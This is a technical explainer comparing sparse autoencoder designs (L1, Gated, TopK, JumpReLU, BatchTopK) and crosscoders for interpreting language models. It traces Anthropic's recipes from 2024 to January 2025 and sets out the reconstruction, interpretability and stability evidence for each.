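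Suppose a JumpReLU feature is the only one active on its inputs, its threshold is 2, and λ is 6.25. At an activation of 2, switching the feature off would add $2^2 = 4$ to the error but remove 6.25 from the penalty. Training therefore raises the threshold until the added error equals the penalty removed, at $\sqrt{6.25} = 2.5$. An L1 penalty with λ at 5 gives the same cutoff, but JumpReLU doesn't shrink the activations above it.

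Training has to estimate this slope from batches of data. Rajamanoharan and colleagues use a straight-through estimator, which runs the real function in the forward pass but substitutes a usable slope when computing gradients. The substitute is zero unless a pre-activation lies in a narrow window around the threshold. An input inside the window contributes $(I_i - \lambda)/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the width of the window. The estimate is noisy if the window is so narrow that few inputs contribute, and biased if it is wide enough to include inputs that aren't borderline. They used a width of 0.001 after scaling the activations to a mean squared length of one.

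The L0 penalty trains only the thresholds. The encoder and decoder weights train on reconstruction error alone, so the sparsity penalty can't directly move the feature directions away from the most accurate ones, as L1 can. JumpReLU also takes less compute to run than TopK, because each feature needs only its own pre-activation and threshold, while TopK has to compare all the features.

### Reconstruction at the same L0

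The three papers used different language models, and only two of them compared their design with an ordinary L1 autoencoder.

| | Gated | TopK | JumpReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | April 2024 | June 2024 | July 2024 |
| Language models | one-layer model, Pythia 2.8B, Gemma 7B | GPT-2 small, GPT-4 | Gemma 2 9B |
| Features in the main comparisons | 131,072 on Gemma 7B (L1: 196,608) | 32,768 and 131,072 | 131,072 |
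| L1 baseline | 2023 recipe | 2023 recipe on GPT-2, parts of April's on GPT-4 | none |

Gated autoencoders take up to 50% more compute to train, so the DeepMind team gave the L1 autoencoders 50% more features. The following results are for the residual stream at layer 20 of Gemma 7B. "Loss added" is the increase in the language model's loss when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the real activations.

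| Autoencoder | L0 | Loss recovered | Loss added | Live features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 27.8 | 97.15% | 0.49 | 88% |
| Gated | 28.0 | 98.53% | 0.25 | 99% |
| Gated | 12.3 | 97.14% | 0.49 | 97% |

At an L0 of 28, the Gated autoencoder did about half as much damage to the language model's predictions as the L1 autoencoder. It matched the L1 autoencoder's accuracy with 12 active features instead of 28. The team found that Gated autoencoders at many sites needed about half as many active features for the same loss recovered. They also had almost no shrinkage. Their reconstructions in the second and third rows were within 1% of the right size, while those of the L1 autoencoder were 12% too small.

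Gao and colleagues found that, with 32,768 features, TopK had a lower reconstruction error than L1 at any given L0. At a fixed L0 of 128, TopK's advantage over L1 grew as the dictionaries got larger. On GPT-2 small, this advantage was larger when measured by the language model's loss than by reconstruction error. TopK and Gated autoencoders had about the same reconstruction error.

Replacing GPT-4's activations with the output of the 16-million-feature autoencoder gave a loss recovered of 98.2%, but the language model then predicted text only as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. This is a reason to prefer the "loss added" column above to loss recovered.

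Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained JumpReLU, Gated and TopK autoencoders at three layers of Gemma 2 9B, on the residual stream and the outputs of the attention and MLP layers. JumpReLU was consistently more accurate than Gated at the same L0, and as accurate as TopK or slightly better. They call it a "mild improvement" over existing methods. They didn't include an ordinary L1 autoencoder, so the evidence for JumpReLU over L1 is indirect and relies on the earlier Gated and TopK results from other language models.

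### How strong the L1 baselines were

The L1 autoencoders in the Gated comparison used decoder vectors of length one, a pre-encoder bias and resampling, as in Anthropic's 2023 recipe. Anthropic published its April recipe in the same month as the Gated paper, so the DeepMind team could hardly have used it. The choice of recipe still matters for the comparison because many of these L1 baselines trained badly. Their share of live features ranged from less than 1% to 99.9%, and the team found it hard to predict.

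Dead features can explain some of the largest gaps. At layer 13, one L1 run with an L0 of 29 had 65% live features and added 0.36 to the language model's loss, while another with nearly the same L0 had only 9% live features and added 0.66. At layer 27, an L1 autoencoder with under 2% live features recovered 47% of the loss, and a Gated one with 32% live features recovered 85%. A recipe that kept more features alive would probably have narrowed these gaps.

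The April recipe probably wouldn't have closed these gaps, however. One L1 run at layer 20 had 99.9% live features and recovered 97.95% of the loss with 46 active features, while gated autoencoders recovered more with 28. The recipe's norm-weighted penalty also doesn't change the amount of shrinkage at the optimum, so it can't remove that part of L1's disadvantage.

OpenAI's GPT-4 experiments are a better test of the April recipe because their L1 autoencoders used the norm-weighted penalty, unconstrained decoder norms and a λ that rose over the first 5% of training. The experiments didn't follow the whole recipe, since OpenAI generally kept the learning rate constant. The L1 autoencoders had few dead features, often fewer than the TopK autoencoders. Gao and colleagues describe the GPT-2 and GPT-4 results as qualitatively similar, though they are less confident in their GPT-4 measurements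 of language model loss.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) criticizes the Gated and TopK comparisons for matching dictionary sizes, measuring accuracy and treating dead features in different ways. Their results also differ on how many features die. The size of the improvement in one paper is therefore a poor guide to what to expect in another setup.

The comparisons also depend on L0, which counts even the weakest activations. The DeepMind team acknowledges that its L1 autoencoders had many weakly active features, and that removing them after training might close some of the gap with little downside. OpenAI tested a similar approach by training ReLU autoencoders with a light L1 penalty and then applying TopK or a JumpReLU threshold. This sometimes worked better than reaching the same L0 with a heavier penalty. Part of the advantage of the new designs therefore comes from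 a selection rule that researchers can add to an L1 autoencoder after training.

An experiment with the decoders alone supports the same conclusion. The DeepMind team discarded the trained encoders and used a slower search algorithm to find good activations for each input. Gated decoders were slightly better at most levels of sparsity, but the best L1 decoder, from a run with an L0 of about 99, was comparable to the best Gated decoder, from a run with an L0 of about 20. So an L1 autoencoder with a light penalty can learn a good dictionary, and its encoder is the weaker part.

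### Whether the features are easier to understand

The tanh penalty had improved reconstruction but made features harder to interpret, so a better tradeoff between L0 and accuracy wasn't enough to justify replacing L1. The Gated team asked raters whether 342 features from Pythia 2.8B and Gemma 7B were interpretable, without telling them which design had produced each one. With "no" scored as 0, "maybe" as 1 and "yes" as 2, Gated features averaged 0.13 higher than L1 features, with a 90% confidence interval of 0 to 0.26. The Gated features were therefore about as interpretable as the L1 features and perhaps slightly more so.

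In one automatic test, OpenAI searched for simple text patterns that predict when each feature is active. The patterns for TopK features caught more than 1.5 times as large a share of the real activations as those for L1 features, with over 90% of the L1 patterns' precision. In another automatic test, covering 61 classification tasks, TopK features were generally better at identifying known properties of text, such as sentiment or language. The L1 autoencoders in both tests were trained on GPT-2 small and so followed the 2023 recipe.

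Rajamanoharan and colleagues had five people rate 405 features from JumpReLU, TopK and Gated autoencoders and found no clear difference between the designs. In an automatic test, Gemini Flash wrote an explanation of each feature and then used it to predict the feature's activations. JumpReLU scored slightly higher than Gated on this test. Neither test included L1 features.

Like tanh, JumpReLU and TopK produced more features active on over 10% of tokens than Gated autoencoders did, and these features tended to be harder to interpret. They made up at most 0.06% of the dictionary, or about 79 of 131,072 features. But 79 such features would account for at least 8 of the fewer than 100 features active on an average token. A random sample of features would almost never include one, so the ratings above barely cover them. Rajamanoharan and colleagues suggest that removing them might also eliminate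 JumpReLU's lead in accuracy over Gated.

### Later comparisons with L1

In SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues tested seven designs. Three of them need a short explanation:

- BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch, so that the number of active features can vary between tokens.
- Matryoshka autoencoders train nested parts of the dictionary to reconstruct the input on their own.
- P-anneal starts with an L1 penalty and gradually makes it more like L0.

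Below an L0 of 100, the ranking from best to worst was BatchTopK, TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, p-anneal and ReLU with L1. Neuronpedia's page mentions ReLU autoencoders trained with Anthropic's April recipe. If the ranking uses those, the older recipe isn't the only reason L1 came last.

The ranking depended on the task. Matryoshka autoencoders did best on five of the eight measures at typical levels of sparsity, although TopK and BatchTopK reconstructed activations more accurately. ReLU autoencoders with about 65,000 features and an L0 above 200 scored best overall at identifying a concept from a single feature, and did about as well as the others at making a model unlearn something. An L0 above 200 is higher than most researchers use, but Anthropic's autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet, with up to 300 active features per token, may have been in that range.

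*SynthSAEBench* matches L0 by automatically adjusting the penalty during training until an L1 or JumpReLU autoencoder reaches a target L0. On its artificial data, JumpReLU and BatchTopK were similar in accuracy and feature quality. As in SAEBench, Matryoshka autoencoders recovered the best features despite poor reconstruction, so the newer designs' better reconstruction doesn't by itself prove that their features are better.

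### Stability across random seeds

Some of the features a sparse autoencoder learns depend on its random starting weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) compared training runs that differed only in the random seed used to set those weights. With about 131,000 features on an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features appeared in runs from different seeds. ReLU autoencoders trained with L1 learned more consistent features across seeds than TopK autoencoders, even at the same level of sparsity.

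*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) confirms that L1 features are more stable than TopK features. Only about 0.3% of the L1 autoencoder's features were unstable, but it explained substantially less variance than TopK, which explained 89% at a comparable L0. BatchTopK was about as unstable as TopK, which suggests that a hard limit on active features causes the instability, whether the limit applies to each token or to a batch. JumpReLU was more stable than TopK and explained a similar amount of variance at the higher levels of sparsity tested.

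L1's stability may come from the fact that, with a fixed decoder, the L1 loss has no separate local minima for the activations. There can be many nearly equally good ways to choose which $k$ features to keep, and small differences early in training could lead to different choices. This argument covers only the activations, and the decoder also changes during training.

The instability of TopK also varies with $k$. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that after a billion training tokens, about 64% of features were stable at a $k$ of 64 and 56% at 128, but almost none at 256. A comparison with L1 at one level of sparsity may therefore not hold at another. The instability may also matter less than these percentages suggest, since *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites evidence that unstable features contribute little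 to reconstruction or prediction. These features lie in small subspaces that recur across seeds, so different runs may represent the same part of the activations with different sets of directions.

Stability across seeds doesn't show that the features an L1 autoencoder learns are the ones the language model uses. An L1 penalty favours merging two features that often occur together, and can produce the same merged feature from every seed. Nanda's nearly dead features also shared an encoder direction across seeds, and they were almost useless.

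## Why Anthropic stayed with L1 in 2024 and what it adopted in January 2025

Anthropic said little about why it kept the L1 penalty in 2024. In August it stated two doubts about the alternatives, though the tests it published alongside those doubts largely resolved them. Any other reasons have to be inferred from publication dates, the tanh experiment in February and how the team measured progress. In January 2025 Anthropic described a recipe without L1.

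### Stated and inferred reasons

In its August 2024 notes, Anthropic acknowledged that designs from other laboratories usually had a better tradeoff between L0 and reconstruction error. But it couldn't tell whether they were a real improvement, because nobody had a systematic way to evaluate how interpretable an autoencoder was. It also noted that the designs might have a better L0 only because they optimize L0 more directly than an L1 penalty does. For example, a threshold that sets barely active features to zero lowers L0 without improving the features that remain.

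Anthropic probably used L1 for the Claude 3 Sonnet autoencoders because of timing. It published them in May 2024, before the TopK paper in June and the JumpReLU paper in July. The Gated paper came out in April, which left little time to test the design before such a large run. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a post by an outside reader, takes the choice as a sign that "the classics work best", noting that the team used neither ghost gradients nor Gated autoencoders. That reads too much into the choice, because Anthropic had tested and dropped ghost gradients but hadn't published any test of Gated autoencoders by then.

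The tanh result is probably a second reason Anthropic stayed with L1. In February, Anthropic had found that a tanh penalty improved both L0 and loss recovered but made the features much harder to interpret. That gave the team good reason to distrust similar improvements in other papers.

A third possible reason, which Anthropic didn't mention, is that the team judged changes by a loss that favoured L1. That loss included the L1 term, with λ at 5. On a single feature with a strength of 10, an autoencoder that removed shrinkage perfectly would have a loss of 50 instead of 43.75. It would score 14% worse, when the team was looking for improvements of 1%. TopK has no penalty term, so its training loss isn't comparable with an L1 loss, and Anthropic needed another measure before it could evaluate the alternatives fairly.

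### The June 2024 comparison

Hoagy Cunningham and Tom Conerly compared TopK and Gated autoencoders with standard ones in Anthropic's June 2024 notes. Rajamanoharan and colleagues cite their findings that TopK autoencoders tended to have more high-frequency features than Gated ones, and that these features tended to be less interpretable when the autoencoder was also less sparse. They also cite the finding that TopK and Gated features were about equally interpretable overall.

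This was a milder form of the problem Anthropic had found with tanh, which may have encouraged caution. But both points compare one new design with another, so they don't show that L1 features were better than either design's.

### Two tests of interpretability

Anthropic's August notes introduced two automatic tests in which a Claude model predicts when a feature is active. In both, it chooses between two answers, so random guessing would be right half the time.

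The sort evaluation measures whether a feature's strongest examples show what it responds to. Claude sees the texts that most strongly activate each of two features, then another text, and decides which feature that text is more likely to activate. Autoencoders often contain clusters of closely related features, so Anthropic also wanted to know whether Claude could tell such features apart.

The contrastive evaluation grew out of a practical problem. Researchers often look for a feature by comparing two prompts that differ in one concept, but the features they find this way can be misleading. A "flower" feature might be active on a description of one kind of flower and silent on another. The test works as follows:

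1. Claude writes two sentences for each concept on a list, which ranges from photosynthesis to sarcasm and unbalanced parentheses in code. One sentence involves the concept, and the other is as similar as possible without it.
2. The test selects features that are active on one sentence but not the other.
3. Claude sees texts that activate the feature and predicts which of the two sentences also does.

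Anthropic scored the contrastive test both by counting every answer equally and by weighting each answer by the feature's activation as a fraction of its maximum. If Claude is right about a feature at 0.9 of its maximum and wrong about one at 0.1, the unweighted score is 50% and the weighted score is 90%. Features that are clear when strongly active but vague when weakly active can therefore still get a high weighted score.

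### The August 2024 case study

Anthropic used these tests to compare six variants of sparse autoencoder. It applied the main change from each outside paper to its own settings and did not try to reproduce the rest of the method. This made the comparison more useful for choosing a recipe but less reliable for judging the original designs.

The standard autoencoder had about 260,000 features and trained on 400 million tokens of activations from a medium-sized model. The April recipe's default of 200,000 steps covers about as much data at its smaller batch size. Claude 3 Haiku answered all the questions.

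The team first decided which scores to trust by varying the number of features and the amount of training, and looking for scores that improved as the training loss fell. Based on earlier experiments, it already strongly believed that a lower loss meant better features. Three scores passed this test: the sort evaluation with random pairs of features, and the contrastive evaluation with and without weighting.

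This method is partly circular, since it selects new measures for their agreement with the old one and so can't reveal a fault they all share. It also makes the outcome harder to dismiss, because L1 later ranked below its rivals on measures the team had chosen for their agreement with an L1 loss.

The team kept the number of features and training tokens constant, varied the strength of the sparsity penalty, and compared the variants' interpretability scores and L0 at different levels of reconstruction error. All the alternatives did better than plain L1. Anthropic called this its most important conclusion and wrote that it reduced the risk of switching to an alternative.

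Shrinkage affects comparisons of autoencoders at equal reconstruction error. Because it adds to the error, an L1 autoencoder needs a lighter penalty to match the others, and a lighter penalty leaves more features weakly active. Weak activations tend to be harder to interpret. Some of the new designs' advantage may therefore come from having fewer weak activations rather than from learning better directions, though this still helps anyone who has to read the features.

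Anthropic thought its tests probably couldn't detect the small differences between the alternatives, and that ease of use, reliability at larger scale and suitability for circuit analysis might matter more. The sort evaluation is also fairly easy because it pairs features at random, and two features picked from 260,000 will usually concern unrelated things.

The tanh penalty no longer had its earlier fault. It produced about as many high-density features as the other variants, and those features were roughly as interpretable. Anthropic's best guess was that the changes in its April recipe had fixed the problem, but it ran no ablations to find out which ones. The February failure therefore came from combining tanh with an older training setup, not from a general property of penalties that level off, and by August the best evidence against replacing L1 no longer held.

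### Crosscoders and the October 2024 penalty

Anthropic nevertheless used an L1 penalty in its next major note on dictionary learning, *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024). The note introduced the crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that reads and reconstructs several layers at once. It can also read the activations of two different models.

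A crosscoder has one list of feature activations but a separate encoder and decoder for each layer. If $a^l$ is the activation vector at layer $l$, then

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_l W_e^l a^l + b_e\Big), \qquad \hat{a}^l = W_d^l f + b_d^l .$$

The loss adds up the reconstruction errors of all the layers and extends the norm-weighted penalty in the same way:

$$\lambda \sum_i f_i \sum_l \lVert d_i^l \rVert_2 .$$

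Here $d_i^l$ is the decoder vector of feature $i$ at layer $l$. The free decoder lengths of the April recipe are essential because they let a feature's decoder vector be long at layers where the feature is strong and close to zero elsewhere. The lengths therefore indicate where the feature is present, which would have been impossible under the 2023 constraint because it fixed the length at one at every layer.

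One alternative was to treat a feature's decoder vectors as one long vector and use its length in the penalty. Suppose a feature has an activation of 1 and decoder lengths of 3 and 4 at two layers. The sum of the lengths is 7, while the length of the combined vector is $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$. Two separate features, one for each layer, would have a penalty of $3 + 4 = 7$ under either rule. Using the combined length therefore lowers the penalty when layers share a feature, while using the sum gives the same penalty either way.

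Lindsey and colleagues used the sum in all their experiments. The sum makes the loss comparable with that of separate autoencoders and is better at finding features that belong to one layer or model. The combined length, however, gives a better tradeoff between reconstruction error and the number of features active across the whole model.

Anthropic tested the crosscoder on an 18-layer model against 18 separate autoencoders. With the same total number of features, the crosscoder had a substantially lower loss because it didn't have to learn the same feature again at every layer. It also needed far fewer active features to describe the whole model at a given error. At large compute budgets, however, it took about twice as much compute as the separate autoencoders to reach the same loss.

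The second use was model diffing, or finding how two models differ. Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 1 million features on the middle layer of both Claude 3 Sonnet and the base model it was fine-tuned from. The features fell into three clear groups: those shared by both models, those specific to Claude 3 Sonnet, and those specific to the base model. Each model had between 4,000 and 5,000 specific features, and most of these were not immediately interpretable.

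### How L1 creates false differences between models

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) shows that many such differences can be artefacts of the L1 penalty. It identifies two ways a concept present in both models can appear to belong only to the fine-tuned one.

They call the first Complete Shrinkage. Suppose a concept always has a strength of 10 in the chat model and 2 in the base model, and λ is 5. The penalty applies to each model's contribution separately, reducing it by λ/2, or 2.5, and setting it to zero if it is weaker than that. The chat contribution falls to 7.5 and the base contribution to zero. The base decoder vector then has length zero, so the concept looks new even though fine-tuning only made it five times stronger.

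The second artefact, Latent Decoupling, occurs because the summed penalty does not favour one shared feature over two model-specific ones. A crosscoder can represent a shared concept with one feature whose decoder lengths are 3 and 4, or with a base-only feature of length 3 and a chat-only feature of length 4 that are always active together. Both arrangements have a penalty of 7 and the same reconstruction, but the second uses an extra feature and makes the models appear to differ where they do not. Minder and colleagues found pairs of supposedly base-only and chat-only features with a cosine similarity of 1.

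To detect both artefacts, they found the scaling factor that best fitted each chat-only feature's contribution to the chat model to the base model's activations, then divided it by the corresponding factor for the chat model. A ratio near zero means the feature really is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near one means it is equally present in both.

They then repeated the calculation on the reconstructions and on the errors. In the first example, the part the crosscoder misses has a length of 2 in the base model and 2.5 in the chat model, so the error ratio is 0.8. Such a high error ratio points to Complete Shrinkage, because the base model's share of the concept is in the error. A high ratio for the reconstructions points to Latent Decoupling, because other features reconstruct the concept in the base model.

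Minder and colleagues trained two crosscoders on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, one with L1 and one with BatchTopK, both at an L0 of 100. The L1 crosscoder had 3,176 chat-only features. Most failed the test, which required an error ratio below 0.2 and a reconstruction ratio below 0.5. Most of the BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-only features passed.

BatchTopK's design avoids both problems. It has no penalty that shrinks a decoder vector towards zero. It also limits the number of active features, so two features for one concept take up two of the limited places instead of one.

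A further experiment tested which features matter to the chat model's behaviour. The researchers added the chat contributions of selected features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the rest of the chat model, and measured how close the predictions came to the real chat model's. Using all the features closed about 78% of the gap near the start of a response for both crosscoders, so the L1 crosscoder had captured the difference between the models as well as the other crosscoder had.

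The L1 crosscoder was much worse than the BatchTopK crosscoder at showing which features made the difference. Minder and colleagues ranked 3,176 features from each crosscoder by how exclusive they looked based on their decoder lengths. With BatchTopK, the top half closed 50% of the gap and the bottom half closed 6%, while with L1 the top half did no better than the bottom half. Ranking the L1 features by the scaling test instead almost matched the BatchTopK result, so researchers can correct for the artefacts after training.

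The main experiments used one pair of small models and one layer, but Minder and colleagues saw similar effects in Llama 3 chat models and in an L1 crosscoder that other researchers had trained. These artefacts are more serious than ordinary shrinkage because a base decoder vector of length zero leads people to the wrong conclusion about a feature, while a reconstruction that is a few percent too short barely changes how they read it.

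Anthropic had a different explanation for why its model-specific features were hard to interpret. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that these features were active about ten times as often as shared ones and often responded to unrelated things. They attributed this to competition for a limited number of features. If a feature reduces the error in one model by 30 at a penalty of 20, its net benefit is 10, while a feature that does the same in two models has a net benefit of 20. A model-specific feature therefore has to be active more often, and on more kinds of input, to match the benefit of a shared one.

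Their toy model supports this. Model-specific features were denser than shared ones with 700 true features and 1,024 available ones, but not with 450 true features and 4,096 available ones. The team then reserved 10,000 of about 250,000 features for content that both models share and gave them a penalty 0.1 to 0.2 times that of the other features. This reduced the competition, and most of the model-specific features became interpretable.

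The two explanations are compatible, but they imply different results from replacing L1. Competition should also occur under BatchTopK, where a shared feature counts once toward the limit on active features and helps reconstruct both models' activations. Yet Minder and colleagues found that BatchTopK's chat-specific features were highly interpretable, and that the least interpretable L1 features were those with the most severe artefacts. The L1 penalty therefore seems to cause much of the problem, at least for Gemma 2 2B.

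### The January 2025 recipe

Anthropic's January 2025 recipe replaces both ReLU and the L1 penalty. Anthropic credits the techniques to Rajamanoharan and colleagues, but it changed their sparsity penalty and part of their training method. For an ordinary autoencoder, the loss on one input is

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda_S \sum_i \tanh\!\big(c\, f_i \lVert d_i \rVert_2\big) + \lambda_P \sum_i \mathrm{ReLU}\!\big(\theta_i - f_i\big)\, \lVert d_i \rVert_2 ,$$

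where $\theta_i$ is the feature's learned JumpReLU threshold. The constant $c$ is 4. Anthropic gives two values for the sparsity coefficient $\lambda_S$, first "around 10" and later a default of 20.

The tanh penalty applies tanh to the same product that the April penalty used, a feature's activation times the length of its decoder vector. With $c = 4$, the penalty levels off quickly, reaching 96% of its maximum when the product is 0.5. It therefore comes close to adding a fixed amount, $\lambda_S$, for each active feature.

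The table compares the activations that minimize the April loss (λ = 5) and the January loss ($\lambda_S$ = 20) for a single feature whose decoder vector has length one.

| True strength | April 2024, L1 | January 2025, tanh |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 10 | 7.5 | 10 |

Under the January penalty, activating a feature lowers the loss only if it removes more than 20 from the error, which requires a strength above $\sqrt{20}$, or about 4.5. Above that cutoff there is practically no shrinkage. But training may not always find the activations that minimize the loss. The penalty is almost flat at an activation of 4, so it would barely push a feature back to zero if the feature had reached 4 while $\lambda_S$ was still small.

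Like Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind, Anthropic trains the thresholds with a straight-through estimator. The DeepMind team sent the sparsity penalty's gradient only to the thresholds, while Anthropic lets gradients through the estimator reach all the parameters. The penalty can therefore also influence the feature directions, as it did under L1.

Anthropic's window around the threshold is 2 units wide, compared with 0.001 in the DeepMind paper. The two teams scale their data differently, but for a 4,096-dimensional model DeepMind's window would be only about 0.06 wide in Anthropic's units. The wider window makes the estimated slope less noisy but more biased.

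The last term of the loss, called the "pre-act loss", is a small penalty on features that don't fire. Anthropic found it "extremely helpful" for reducing dead features. The printed formula contains $f_i$, which is zero for every silent feature, but the term's name suggests that it uses the value before JumpReLU. If so, it pushes a silent feature's pre-activation up towards the threshold on every input, with a force that doesn't depend on how far below the threshold the pre-activation is.

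The coefficient $\lambda_P$ is only 0.000003 because features are inactive on almost all tokens. A feature that is active on one token in 100,000 gets this push on the other 99,999, which adds up to about 0.3 times its decoder length. A much larger coefficient would outweigh the few inputs on which the feature is useful.

This remedy is simpler than ghost gradients or OpenAI's AuxK because it only makes a feature more likely to fire. Once the feature fires, it depends on the ordinary reconstruction error to learn a useful direction.

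In the April recipe the biases start at zero, so about 17 million features in a dictionary of 34 million would be active on each input at the start of training. The January recipe uses a sample of the data to set each feature's bias so that the feature fires on a fraction $10{,}000/m$ of inputs, where $m$ is the number of features. About 10,000 features are then active on each input, whatever the size of the dictionary. Anthropic thinks this is important for avoiding dead features. One plausible reason is that the penalty no longer has to switch off millions of features before they have learned anything.

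The sparsity coefficient $\lambda_S$ now rises linearly throughout training, instead of only over the first 5%. Halfway through a run with a final value of 20, the coefficient is 10, and the cutoff for a lone feature is about 3.2 instead of 4.5. The weakest features drop out first, and the rest have more time to improve before the cutoff reaches them.

The January schedule makes it harder to treat checkpoints from one long run as if they were shorter runs, as Anthropic had done in August. An early checkpoint has trained with a lighter penalty as well as for fewer steps, so its loss and L0 aren't comparable with those of a finished run.

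### What survived from April 2024

When Anthropic abandoned L1, it kept the norm-weighting, which it had called the most important change of the April recipe, with its unconstrained decoder lengths and its product of activation and length. It also kept the input scaling, the zero initialization of the decoder bias, the encoder without a pre-encoder bias, the main Adam settings, gradient clipping and the learning-rate decay over the last 20% of training.

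| | April 2024 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Activation function | ReLU | JumpReLU |
| Penalty on activation × decoder length | L1 | tanh |
| Sparsity coefficient | rises to 5 over the first 5% of training | rises to 10 or 20 over the whole run |
| Remedy for dead features | none | pre-activation loss |
| Encoder biases at the start | zero | set by firing rate |
| Decoder lengths at the start | 0.05 to 1, typically 0.1 | about 0.58 |

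The last entry follows from the range of the random starting weights. Decoder vectors now start nearly six times as long as was typical in the April recipe, so Anthropic no longer considered it essential to start with short vectors that change direction quickly.

Anthropic also repeated the April formulas for converting a trained autoencoder to unit-length decoder vectors, but these are incomplete for JumpReLU because they leave out the threshold. For example, a feature with a pre-activation of 3, a threshold of 2 and a decoder length of 0.5 is active and contributes a vector of length 1.5. The conversion halves its pre-activation to 1.5, which is below the threshold, so the feature would become inactive. Multiplying the threshold by the decoder length as well lowers it to 1 and keeps the feature active.

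Other groups have kept norm-weighting without L1. Minder and colleagues' BatchTopK crosscoder selects features by their activation times the sum of their decoder lengths. *Llama Scope* (2024), a collection of 256 autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B, includes the decoder length in its TopK selection. If it used activation alone, a feature with an activation of 3 and a decoder length of 0.5 would rank above one with an activation of 2 and a length of 1, although the first contributes less to the reconstruction.

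Anthropic published no comparison between the January and April recipes. The August case study supports replacing L1 with one of several alternatives, but it doesn't show that this combination of JumpReLU, tanh and the pre-activation loss is better than TopK or Gated autoencoders. Since the August tests could barely distinguish the alternatives, Anthropic may have chosen this combination for convenience. A tanh penalty fits easily into an existing L1 training loop, and Anthropic already had experience with it.

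### Practice after January 2025

Anthropic's use of an L1 penalty in a later publication doesn't necessarily mean that the team had returned to it. In February 2025, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues used L1 in a crosscoder "for simplicity of exposition", while noting that the "more performant" tanh and TopK penalties would work just as easily. A similar reason may explain some of the L1 results in Anthropic's earlier notes, including the crosscoders of October 2024. Anthropic's own tests had favoured the alternatives two months earlier, and Lindsey and colleagues gave no reason for using L1 in those crosscoders.

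Anthropic was still using sparse autoencoders in its safety work in June 2026. It wrote that month that its researchers use them to find features behind worrying behaviour in transcripts, and that features for syntax and particular words often make this harder. A project in its fellowship programme therefore averaged the activations of the open model Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct over a whole turn of conversation before training an autoencoder on them.

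The note on that project doesn't name the sparsity penalty. In its tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the right turn out of ten 74% of the time using turn-averaged features and 95% of the time using ordinary features, but it preferred the turn-averaged features as a full description of a turn in 77% of cases.
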